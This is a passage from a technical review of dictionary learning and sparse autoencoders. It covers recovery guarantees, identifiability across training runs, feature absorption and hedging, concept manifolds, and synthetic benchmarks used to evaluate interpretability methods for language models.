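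The theorem requires few supports but an enormous number of samples, $m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$. The proof relies on a group of $k$ samples that share a support in the true dictionary and also share one in the rival dictionary. In the worst case, the samples are spread over all the rival's possible supports, so only a huge number of samples guarantees such a group. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations of small cases, a small fraction of that number was nearly always enough.

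### What random supports make possible

Far fewer samples are needed if atoms occur together at random. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) studies dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions, $n$, in which each atom is active in each sample independently with the same probability. It proves that a constant times $n \log n$ samples are enough to determine the dictionary. For 300 atoms, $n \log n$ is about 1,700. Requiring $k+1$ samples per support, with $k = 5$ active atoms in each sample, would take about 117 billion samples.

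Their proof considers one atom at a time and lists its weights across all the samples. If there are 6,000 samples and each atom is active in one of every 60, each list has about 100 non-zero entries. Adding the lists for two atoms gives about 198 non-zero entries, because the two rarely overlap. Mixing lists nearly always makes them less sparse, so the sparsest lists that can be extracted from the data are the true ones. This argument would be much weaker if two atoms usually occurred together.

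Spielman and colleagues used the same idea to build what they believed was the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee. It uses linear programming to search for sparse lists, and it works when each sample has at most about $\sqrt{n}$ active atoms. But it can't handle an overcomplete dictionary, because data in 300 dimensions can yield only 300 independent lists and so can't directly supply 2,000.

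Arora, Ge and Moitra solved the overcomplete case for dictionaries with low coherence. Their algorithm never guesses the dictionary at the start. It first works out which samples share an atom:

1. Take the inner product of every pair of samples. If two samples share one atom, that atom contributes at least 1 in absolute value. If they share none, the inner product is a sum of small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. Link the two samples if the inner product exceeds ½ in absolute value.
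2. Choose a linked pair and look for other samples that contain the same atom. Three samples with an atom in common will have many neighbours in common, because most other samples containing that atom are linked to all three. Without a common atom, a fourth sample can be linked to all three only by coincidence.
3. Collect the samples that contain a given atom. The direction in which they vary most is close to the atom itself. Averaging them, after matching their signs, gives a more exact answer.

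Steps 1 and 2 both depend on randomness. The weights must average zero, or the small terms in step 1 may add up instead of cancelling. The supports must be nearly independent, or the coincidences in step 2 will be common. Specifically, the chance that a few particular atoms are all active can be at most a constant factor higher than if the atoms were independent. This amounts to a limit on the PMI between atoms. If "goalkeeper" and "penalty" were separate atoms that nearly always appeared together, the algorithm could easily recover them as one.

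Step 3 resembles the way k-SVD updates an atom, so the proof helps explain why k-SVD can work. However, k-SVD uses its current dictionary to decide which samples contain an atom, and that dictionary may be far from the true one. This circularity makes guarantees for k-SVD hard to prove.

### Do the guarantees cover word vectors?

Arora and colleagues' dictionaries use five of about 2,000 atoms per word, so the coherence guarantee applies only if the coherence is below $1/9$, or 0.111. No set of 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions can have a coherence below about 0.053, which doesn't rule out a suitable dictionary. But 2,000 random atoms form about two million pairs, and the largest cosine among them is typically about 0.3, so the guarantee covers at most two atoms per word. Random atoms would need about 2,000 dimensions to get below 0.111, and the dictionary would then no longer be overcomplete.

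The number of samples is a much bigger problem. Five atoms out of 2,000 can form about $2.7 \times 10^{14}$ supports, but the vocabulary has only 68,430 words, so at most about one support in four billion can occur.

| Guarantee | Requirement for five of 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Known dictionary, spark | above 10 | 301 for random atoms |
| Known dictionary, coherence | below 0.111 | about 0.3 for random atoms |
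| Unknown dictionary, all supports (Hillar and Sommer) | $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ samples | 68,430 words |
| Unknown dictionary, 2,000 supports (Garfinkle and Hillar) | $2.1 \times 10^{18}$ samples | 68,430 words |
| Efficient algorithm (Arora, Ge and Moitra) | about 1.6 million samples, times an unknown constant | 68,430 words |

The efficient algorithm would also fail at its first step. With random atoms, five per sample and weights of ±1, two samples that share no atom would typically have an inner product of about ±0.29. About 8% of such pairs would exceed ½ in absolute value by chance, but only about 1.2% of all pairs share an atom, so most of the links between samples would be false. Word vectors also violate the assumption about signs, since nearly all the weights that k-SVD found were positive.

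The guarantee is stronger if the dictionary is known and its atoms are random. A standard bound for random matrices implies that RIP holds for groups of ten atoms in such a dictionary. Even in the worst group, two codes for the same vector would differ by at most about 15 times the reconstruction error. The atoms that k-SVD finds aren't random, though, and related topics probably have cosines much larger than 0.3. Arora and colleagues say that two discourses look quite different to people once their inner product is below 0.5, so a dictionary could contain many pairs with cosines near that value and no obvious duplicates.

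The worst-case guarantees therefore don't cover the published word vectors, but k-SVD may still have recovered the atoms. Garfinkle and Hillar stress that their conditions are sufficient and that nobody has shown them to be necessary. The proofs must rule out every possible alternative dictionary, including ones that no algorithm would ever produce. The partial agreement between repeated runs of k-SVD is more informative about these vectors than the theorems are.

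Codes seem to be recoverable for real images, although nobody has verified the conditions. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that used a random matrix to compress 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images to half their size. Sparse coding of the compressed patches produced atoms that looked like noise, but correlating the resulting codes with the original patches revealed the familiar oriented edges. The compression had apparently preserved the codes, as the theory predicts when the solution is unique.

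Conversely, training may fail to find a unique solution even when one exists. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 vectors from 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions, with five atoms per vector. The spark of such a dictionary is well above 10, but the atoms of an ordinary SAE had an average cosine of only 0.48 with the true ones. They also trained a variant that must reconstruct each vector from only the first n features on its list, for many values of n, so that the most useful features come first. Its atoms reached an average cosine of 0.81. Its reconstruction error was less than a third of the ordinary SAE's, so training had left the ordinary SAE with a poor solution when a much better one was available.

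### When the atoms agree but the codes don't

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask whether two SAEs trained separately on the same data learn nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. This is a more modest goal than recovery, and researchers can measure it without knowing the true atoms. Agreement doesn't prove recovery, but if two runs disagree, at least one must be wrong.

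Most earlier comparisons covered only the atoms. Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary much like the three atoms in the plane to prove that this isn't enough. It contains two perpendicular atoms and two more in the same plane, so either pair can be combined to form any vector in that plane. Two SAEs could share this dictionary and reconstruct the data equally well, but represent the same input with different features.

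The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. In the proof, all the atoms lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions, which would be very strange for a trained SAE. The abstract says the paper shows "theoretically" that SAEs are highly unstable, which is more than the theorem proves.

Wang and colleagues cite a result that seems to contradict this one. According to that result, if a TopK SAE (which keeps the $k$ largest features and sets the rest to zero) is exactly sparse and has no reconstruction error, its spark is above $2k$ and its features are unique. That conclusion also requires the encoder to return every possible sparse code unchanged, including codes that never occur in the data. No encoder can do this for Nelson and colleagues' dictionary, because one vector has several codes.

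### Checking only the combinations that occur

Checking full RIP is infeasible for an SAE of realistic size. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active per code, there are about $10^{170}$ groups of 80 atoms to check. Nelson and colleagues therefore propose an approximate RIP, which applies the same inequality only to groups formed by combining the supports of two inputs from the data. The dictionary must not shrink or stretch any code on the combined support too much.

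This is close to what Garfinkle and Hillar did ten years earlier. Their example with six atoms works because the dictionary has to behave well only on unions of two supports that occur. Nelson and colleagues turn the idea into something researchers can estimate for a trained SAE and improve during training.

Their main theorem concerns two SAEs that both satisfy approximate RIP and reconstruct every input with a small error. It has two further conditions on the data:

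- For every atom, some two inputs must have that atom and no other in common, and no two atoms may always occur together.
- Among the inputs with a given support, the weights must vary freely enough to fill out all $k$ dimensions.

Under these conditions and some technical ones, the two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

Nelson and colleagues corrected the condition on the weights after the paper was accepted. While formalising the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found that the original condition was too weak. It required varied weights among inputs that share a support in one SAE, but the proof needed inputs that also share a support in the other. The corrected condition ensures that such inputs exist.

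Current SAEs far exceed the error limit. For codes with 40 atoms, the paper's formula requires an error below about 0.7% of the input's length, even if the atoms in each group are perpendicular. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model had errors of around 40%. The theorem therefore shows which properties should help, but it doesn't guarantee that any SAE now in use is stable.

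### The identifiable SAE

Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK SAE in three ways. First, they allowed negative weights, using the method from *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025), which keeps the $k$ features with the largest absolute values. An ordinary SAE can't use negative weights, so it may need one atom for "male" and another, pointing the opposite way, for "female". Such a pair has an absolute cosine near 1, which makes the coherence guarantee useless. With signed weights, one atom can represent both.

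Nelson and colleagues then added a penalty that encourages approximate RIP. For each input, the penalty takes the 80 atoms that respond most strongly, twice as many as the code will keep. It sums each atom's squared cosines with the other 79, then averages these sums. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the average would be about 0.10. They call the SAE with signed weights and this penalty iSAE, for "identifiable SAE".

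The last change gives the encoder more steps. Zhu and colleagues show that the usual SAE encoder amounts to a single step of a classical sparse coding algorithm, starting from a code of all zeros. A single step sets each atom's coefficient without accounting for the atoms that overlap with it. The multistep version, iSAE-ME, runs five steps, each starting from the previous step's code, and adds about 10–15% to training time.

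The team first tested on synthetic data, generating 768-dimensional vectors from 4,096 random atoms, with 40 atoms per vector. They then used activations of the same dimension from Pythia-160M, a small language model. The table compares SAEs that differ only in their random seeds. "Atoms" is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms. "Supports" is the number of features active in both codes, divided by the number active in either.

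| | Artificial data: error | atoms | supports | Pythia: error | atoms | supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed weights | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, iSAE-ME is almost perfectly stable across runs. The runs have very probably found the true atoms, since their error on noiseless data is nearly zero, although the paper doesn't compare the learned atoms with the true ones. No worst-case guarantee comes close to covering this result. For 40 atoms per vector, the coherence guarantee needs a coherence below 0.013, and no dictionary of this size can get below 0.033. Training also used about 82 million vectors, which can cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{96}$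 possible supports. However, the supports were random, which is the favourable case that Spielman and colleagues identified.

The artificial data also show that an SAE can have good atoms and bad codes. With signed weights but a one-step encoder, the atoms of different runs had an average cosine of 0.935, yet the supports overlapped by only 0.487. When Nelson and colleagues kept these dictionaries and computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that adds one atom at a time and refits all the weights, the overlap rose to 0.914. The one-step encoder was therefore responsible for most of the disagreement. (The very low scores for TopK are less informative. The true weights were both positive and negative, and an SAE with only positive weights would need 8,192 atoms to represent them exactly.)

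The results for Pythia are much less consistent. Signed weights alone gave the most stable atoms and supports. The penalty did reduce its score from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value for random directions, and the stability of the supports found by matching pursuit rose from 0.398 to 0.472, but the SAE's own supports became less stable. The multistep encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable supports, slightly worse than those of the ordinary TopK SAE. It did better than TopK on a comparison that included the sizes of the weights, with an average difference of 0.297 relative to the length of the codes, against 0.492 for TopK. Features that only one run used must therefore have had fairly small weights.

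The penalty did help for DINOv2, a vision model, where the supports of iSAE overlapped by 0.585, compared with 0.519 for TopK. The multistep encoder again reduced both the error and the stability.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mostly from difficulties in training, though they say their dictionaries may also be too small. Training difficulties would explain why the extra encoder steps help so much on artificial data and not on Pythia. But the artificial data was built to have an exact sparse code, and nobody knows whether Pythia's activations have one. If they aren't close to sums of 40 atoms from any dictionary of 4,096, several dictionaries may fit about equally well, and better training might not make the runs agree.

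## What happens when features are correlated, nested or curved

The efficient algorithms for learning a dictionary come with proofs that assume the atoms occur together more or less at random. Real concepts don't. A text about dogs is also about animals, and "goalkeeper" often comes with "penalty". Work on word vectors uses several other independence assumptions too, and recovery by sparse coding doesn't rely on most of them:

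| What is independent | Who assumes it | Does sparse coding rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Words, once the discourse is fixed | the random-walk model, to derive PMI | No |
| Word vectors, as random draws | the first version of the random-walk model | No, and it rules out shared atoms |
| The supports of codes: knowing that one atom is active tells you nothing about the others | proofs that an algorithm finds the dictionary | Yes, at least roughly |
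| Components: knowing a word's value on one tells you nothing about its value on another | ICA | No |
| Effects of attributes: each one multiplies co-occurrence by its own factor | the attribute model | No |

The proofs about supports still hold when there is some dependence between atoms. But they apply to exact sparse codes, while an SAE minimises the sum of reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. If the true dictionary doesn't minimise that sum, more data won't make the SAE recover it.

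### Which features an optimal dictionary can keep apart

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the standard objective

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|x - b - \sum_j z_j w_j\big\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j z_j\Big]$$

where the atoms $w_j$ have length 1, the weights $z_j$ can't be negative, and $b$ is a constant vector. The analysis makes no assumption about where the data came from. It looks for properties that a solution must have if no small change can improve it. For any two features $j$ and $k$, one such property is

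$$\min_{z_k=0}\frac{z_j}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]} \;\le\; 1-\cos\theta_{jk} \;\le\; \max_{z_k=0}\frac{z_j}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}$$

Here $\theta_{jk}$ is the angle between the two atoms, $\mathbb{E}[z_j]$ is the average weight of feature $j$ over all inputs, and the minimum and maximum cover only the inputs where feature $k$ is off. (The full condition considers all the other features at once and is stricter.)

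Suppose two independent features are each active on 10% of inputs, with a weight of 1. When one is off, the other's ratio is sometimes 0 and sometimes 10. Since $1-\cos\theta$ lies between 0 and 2, the pair passes at any angle.

Suppose the two features are strongly correlated, so that when one is active the other is active 90% of the time. Each is still occasionally on while the other is off, so the ratio still runs from 0 to 10 and the pair still meets the condition. "Cat" and "dog" would meet it even if no text ever mentioned both. The condition depends on the range of values a feature takes while the other is off, not on how often it takes them. Features therefore don't have to be fully independent for an optimal dictionary to keep them separate. When Dorrell trained small dictionaries on artificial pairs of features, the features stayed separate only when the pair met the condition.

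"Animal" and "dog" fail the condition. Suppose 10% of texts are about animals, including the 2% that are about dogs. When "animal" is off, "dog" is always off too, so both ends of the range are 0 and $\cos\theta$ must be 1. The two atoms would have to point in the same direction, which would make them one atom. At any other angle, some small change improves the dictionary.

We can find that change by taking the two directions to be perpendicular. A dog text has the vector animal + dog, and the true dictionary codes it with two weights of 1. If the "dog" atom tilts slightly toward "animal" and the "animal" weight on dog texts falls to match, the reconstruction is still exact. When a tenth of the "animal" part has moved into the "dog" atom, the weights on a dog text sum to 1.905 instead of 2. When all of it has moved, the "dog" atom points halfway between the two directions, its weight is 1.41,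 and the "animal" weight is 0. The average sum over all texts falls from 0.120 to 0.108. The penalty falls at every step, so training can reach this solution without passing through a worse one.

Real nesting has exceptions. For example, "hot dog" contains "dog" but doesn't refer to an animal. A single exception satisfies the condition for the pair, but the condition is necessary, not sufficient. In this example, the share of "animal" that moves into the "dog" atom is roughly $\lambda$ times the number of ordinary dog texts per exception, up to a maximum of 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, about a tenth moves when there is one exception for every ten ordinary dog texts, and all of it moves when there is one for every hundred.

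Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model. He tested about 14 million ordered pairs drawn from 3,700 features, and none violated the condition on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. The test is weak because a pair needs only a few exceptions to pass, but some pairs did fail on French Wikipedia. In one of them, a feature for French loan words was on whenever a feature for "as" or "like" was.

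Under this objective, a feature that is usually on can also get two atoms, which a reader could mistake for two concepts. For data along a single line, Dorrell proves that a variable gets one atom if it is at its lowest value more than half the time, and otherwise two atoms pointing in opposite directions. Other researchers had already found such pairs in SAEs for the language model Gemma 2, and the pairs disappeared when the researchers allowed signed weights.

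### Splitting and absorption

In absorption, a narrow feature takes over cases that belong to a broad one, as "dog" does above. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that responds to "Mary" and "Jane" but not to "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature. Such gaps are easy to miss because the broad feature looks fine if you read its strongest examples.

In splitting, the broad feature disappears. With enough atoms, "dog", "cat" and every other kind of animal can each have an atom that includes the "animal" part. These narrow features never occur together, which Dorrell's condition allows, and each text needs only one of them. Dorrell regards absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". So a language model doesn't necessarily lack a general concept of mathematics just because a larger SAE has separate features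 for geometry and topology but no general one.

The narrow features also need not match any real structure in the data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data drawn from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, with no finer structure. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower sum of error and penalty than the best dictionary of two features.

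Dorrell shows that with unlimited atoms, the best dictionary keeps splitting features until it has one atom for every direction in which any data lie, measured from $b$. If an input uses two atoms, a new atom that points straight at the input can represent it with a smaller total weight. This applies even to independent features. "Red" and "triangle" satisfy the condition above, so no small adjustment would merge them, but adding a separate atom for red triangles would still lower the penalty.

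The same pressure exists for word vectors. K-SVD has no penalty on the weights, but it limits each word to five atoms, so an atom that covers both "animal" and "dog" leaves room for another atom. Some atoms of discourse could easily combine features in this way.

There is good evidence of absorption in at least one language model. As Shi and colleagues recount, David Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with a feature for words that begin with "s". The feature agreed fairly well with a supervised classifier (an F1 of 0.81) but didn't respond to "short", which had its own feature. When they switched off the "short" feature, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 400. No other feature had an effect above 0.5. The effect vanished when they removed the "starts with s" direction from the "short" atom, so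 that atom had been carrying the spelling information.

In a wider survey, up to about 35% of cases showed absorption, and the rate rose with larger dictionaries and sparser codes. These rates depend on hand-picked thresholds and cover only first letters. Absorption is probably also why Peng and colleagues' "starts with a" feature stopped responding to most "ab" words in a middle-sized dictionary.

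### Hedging

A dictionary that is too small has a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single feature on data built from two perpendicular true features. Ideally, the SAE would represent the more common feature and ignore the other.

| How the rarer feature occurs | What the SAE's one feature represents | Does a stronger sparsity penalty help? |
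|---|---|---|
| Independently of the commoner one | the commoner feature alone | Not needed |
| Only together with it | a mixture of both | No |
| More often with it than without it | a mixture of both | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Less often with it than without it | the commoner feature minus some of the rarer one | No |

In the nested case, the more common feature was active on 25% of inputs, and the rarer one on a fifth of those. The learned atom's cosine with the rarer feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the more common one. This mixing reduces squared error. Ignoring the constant vector $b$, the best single direction for these data leans 13 degrees from the more common feature toward the rarer one, which gives a ratio of 0.24 and reduces the error from 0.050 to 0.038. Because "dog" is sometimes active when "animal" is, including a little of "dog" every time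 "animal" is active lowers the average error.

Reconstruction error causes hedging, which is worst in small dictionaries, while the sparsity penalty causes absorption, which gets worse as dictionaries grow. Any correlation between features can produce hedging, but absorption requires nested features. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two features, it learned both correctly in the two cases with ordinary correlation, as Dorrell's condition would suggest.

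Dorrell's theory also predicts hedging. If a dictionary has an atom for "dog" but none for "labrador", the best "dog" atom must tilt toward "labrador", even if the two features' directions are perpendicular. A missing feature doesn't distort the dictionary's atoms if it varies freely while the other features are off.

To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 atoms to trained SAEs, continued training, and measured how far the old atoms moved along the directions of the new ones. If an old atom had contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own atom. They subtracted the movement along 64 random directions and compared each SAE with a copy that had the same extra training. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 atoms, the old atoms moved much more in small dictionaries than in large ones, but the movement never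 reached zero.

In one case, a single feature added to a dictionary of 8,192 came to represent stylesheet links in web pages. The old atom that changed most in response was for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. The example is convincing because the two features are so clearly related, but the measure shows only that old atoms shed part of the new ones. It does not show whether the new atoms are themselves pure.

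### A benchmark with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these difficulties in one artificial data set, in which every vector is a sparse sum of directions. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time. Individual features are active between 0.05% and 40% of the time. The data set arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees, where each feature has up to four children and a child can be active only if its parent is. Two children of the same parent are never active together, like "dog" and "bird" under "animal" in a text that mentions only one creature. The features also have weak random correlations.

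They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on 200 million vectors and matched each learned feature with a true one. They then measured how closely the directions in each pair agreed, and used F1 to score how well the learned feature predicted when the true one was active.

| Design | Recovery of features | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | best (F1 up to about 0.88) | poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | intermediate, almost equal | intermediate |
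| Standard, with a penalty on the weights | poor | poor |
| Matching pursuit | poor | best |

A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct each input several times, here from its first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 features, which encourages it to put general features first. BatchTopK keeps the largest weights across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold.

Supervised classifiers trained on the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974. Each classifier is a weighted sum with a threshold, much like one feature of a JumpReLU encoder, so a simple encoder could detect these features far better than any of the SAEs did. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from labels, and the difficulty for an SAE is finding the right weights without them.

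The matching pursuit SAE has the strongest encoder, which chooses atoms one at a time, much as k-SVD does. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the true directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved but its recovery of those directions got worse. Reconstruction got worse in the other designs, as expected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's explanation is that a strong encoder can use accidental overlaps to reduce the remaining error with atoms unrelated to the input.

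By contrast, Nelson and colleagues' multistep encoder produced nearly perfect agreement between runs on artificial data, but their features were independent and their dictionary had as many atoms as true features. In SynthSAEBench, the dictionary has room for only a quarter of the features. A stronger encoder probably helps if the model can learn the right dictionary and does harm if it can't. That supports Bricken and colleagues' worry that an iterative solver might be "too strong".

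Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the weakness to SAEs and their training, since the linear representation hypothesis holds here by design. One could object that some hedging is inevitable, because a dictionary of 4,096 atoms cannot contain 16,384 features. They reply that SAEs for language models also have fewer atoms than there are features, which is likely but hard to verify.

SAEs can also fail to recover features when they have room for all of them. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained standard SAEs, usually with 256 learned features, on 256 true features in 64 dimensions. The share of true features in parent–child pairs varied from none to all. Across 200 training runs, no SAE recovered the whole dictionary, and none merged a pair in the way theory predicts. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the codes were 10 to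 28 times as dense as the true ones, and a typical true feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest learned feature. Doubling the amount of training made almost no difference.

The SAEs did about as badly with no nested pairs as with half the features in pairs, so nesting wasn't the main problem. Dorrell's theory describes the best possible dictionary, and these SAEs never came close to learning either the true dictionary or the merged one. With about eight features active in 64 dimensions, the task was also harder than in many toy models. We may therefore learn little about a badly trained SAE from predictions about optimal dictionaries, though the absorption in Gemma shows that those predictions sometimes hold in practice.

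### Features that fill a plane or a curve

Some concepts have no single direction to recover. The months, for example, lie on a circle. This contradicts the assumption of one atom per concept, but models could still combine features by adding vectors.

A sparsity penalty favours breaking up the circle. Because the weights can't be negative, one natural dictionary has four atoms, which point in both directions along two perpendicular axes. The total weight for a month is 1 if it lies on an axis and 1.37 if it doesn't, with an average of 1.24. With one atom per month, the total weight is always 1. No two of these twelve atoms are used together, so they also pass Dorrell's condition. An SAE with enough atoms should therefore learn "January", "February" and so on as separate features, and a reader could easily miss the circle.

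Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this in general. They model an activation as a sum of points, each taken from one of many low-dimensional shapes, which they call manifolds. An ordinary feature is the special case where the shape is a ray. They distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of atoms spans the whole shape, and all of them take part wherever the point lies.
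- **Shattering:** each atom covers its own piece of the shape, like the twelve month atoms.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping atoms respond at each point, and no small group accounts for the shape.

They first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. SAEs with 512 features came closest to capturing the shapes when about four features were active at a time. The shapes shattered when fewer features were active and were diluted when more were.

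They then trained five kinds of SAE, with 64 to 256 active features, on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and examined concepts such as days, years, colours and temperatures. For each shape, they added features one by one, choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of features was well above the shape's dimension, so on average the SAEs were in the diluted regime.

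For days of the week, individual features responded to particular days. For years, most SAEs had some features for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. That is a sensible way to describe a year, and a curve is not clearly more correct. But Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations along the shapes, for example from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", and the model's output changed smoothly. This suggests that the model uses the positions in between, which separate atoms for the two days would hide.

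Researchers may be able to reassemble the pieces afterwards. The team fitted a statistical model of which features are active together or exclude each other, then looked for tightly linked groups. This recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for the uncertainty of scientific measurements. The cosines between atoms did not reveal the groups, because atoms for distant parts of a shape can point in very different directions. The team regards this grouping as a workaround, since features that belong to several shapes make the groups less distinct.

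### Hierarchical designs and larger dictionaries

One response to nesting is to build it into the SAE. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because the first few features must reconstruct every input on their own, so an "animal" feature that failed to fire on some animals would increase the reconstruction error. *Tree SAE* arranges features in an explicit hierarchy. *C²R* (2026) keeps the usual design but adds a penalty for spreading one concept over several features.

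Matryoshka SAEs hedge, however, because their first 128 features are in effect a very small dictionary. Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some "dog" to the encoder for the "animal" feature, whereas absorption subtracts it. In a toy model with one parent and three children, cutting the weight on the small dictionary's loss to a quarter of its usual value made the two errors nearly cancel, and the SAE learned almost exactly the right features. A milder adjustment improved several scores on Gemma-2-2B. But no single setting cancels both errors for every family of features, because the children occur more often in some families than in others.

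Such designs also depend on the data being hierarchical. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which the features were unrelated and equally common. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03%. Shi and colleagues add that designers build the hierarchy into a Matryoshka SAE, so finding general features at the top doesn't show that the language model organises them that way.

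Another response is to use a larger dictionary, which reduces hedging. In Plascencia's experiments this helped more than anything else, and going from 256 to 512 learned features raised the share of true features with a close match from 0.1% to 3.6%. But a larger dictionary can make absorption worse. Shi and colleagues review a comparison of more than 200 SAEs in which going from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction in every design but also increased absorption in every design except Matryoshka.

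Peng and colleagues' recovery principle seems more optimistic, because under it larger dictionaries recover more of the true atoms, while in Dorrell's limit they end up with an atom for every direction in the data. The difference comes from how each theory treats sparsity. Dorrell's objective penalizes every unit of weight, so combining "animal" and "dog" always lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues cap the number of active atoms, and using fewer than the cap brings no benefit. If the cap is high enough, the true dictionary and the one with absorption fit equally well, which is consistent with their result that nested features don't have fully determined directions.

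A high limit on the number of active features probably explains why longer codes closed the gaps in the "starts with a" feature, but the limit can also be too high. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs with too few active features mixed correlated ones, and SAEs with too many learned a different kind of mixture. The right limit depends on how many features are truly active, which nobody knows for a language model.

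## What interpretability scores and repeated training runs show

Since a language model's true features are unknown, researchers judge an SAE by whether its features are easy to describe, help with practical tasks, and reappear in another training run. One way to test the reliability of these criteria is to apply them where the true features are known, or where there should be little to find.

### Independent features in a crowded space

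*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data without the correlations and hierarchies that lead to absorption and hedging. The data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions. Each input was a weighted sum of about 20 features, which were active independently of one another. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, with a target of 20 active per input. In one version, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. In the other, the frequencies ranged from about 6% to once in 300,000 inputs, to imitate the long tail of rare features that SAEs find in practice.

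When all features were equally frequent, three of the four SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had an atom with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit of 20 features on every input. That is a little surprising, because the true number varied, typically between 15 and 25, and BatchTopK can adapt to such variation while TopK can't.

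With long-tailed frequencies, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

These percentages weight every feature equally, however rare it is. Given the frequencies in this test, the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of the activity in the data, and the most common 43% produce nearly 99%. An SAE that finds only common features therefore captures much of the activity, which helps account for the high explained variance. But someone looking for a particular rare feature would probably not find it.

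The test may not be fair, because it is close to the limit of what sparse recovery allows. The number of dimensions that random atoms need to satisfy RIP scales with $k\log(m/k)$, which is about 101 for 20 active features out of 3,200. Even if the constant in front of that expression were only 1, 100 dimensions would be slightly too few.

A one-step encoder has little chance of finding the right codes here, even if it uses the true directions. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a cosine of about ±0.1. If every active feature had a weight of 1, the 20 active features together would shift each reading by about ±0.45. Readings would then be about 1 ± 0.45 for active features and 0 ± 0.45 for inactive ones. Around 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would have readings above 1, twice the number of active features.

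This difficulty doesn't explain why the three designs failed when frequencies were equal, since TopK learned nearly the whole dictionary from the same kind of data. It may explain part of the failure in the long-tailed version, where full recovery has not been shown to be possible with any method.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, because real features are correlated. But real activations may also be less crowded. Nelson and colleagues' artificial data had 768 dimensions and a $k\log(m/k)$ of about 185. On that data, their multistep encoder gave almost identical results in every run. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B used 160 of 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions, so $k\log(m/k)$ was about 980. If those numbers are roughly right, the real problem leaves more room than the artificial one.

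Training details seem to matter too. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK matched the true directions best and Matryoshka worst, but Matryoshka had the best recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own comparison. The two teams used different measures and settings, so it is too early to say which design recovers features best.

### Autoencoders with random parts

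Much as Olshausen and Field had tried untrained basis functions on photographs, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs for real activations with three versions that can't fully learn:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each feature responds to, and only the activation thresholds and the atoms learn.
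- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

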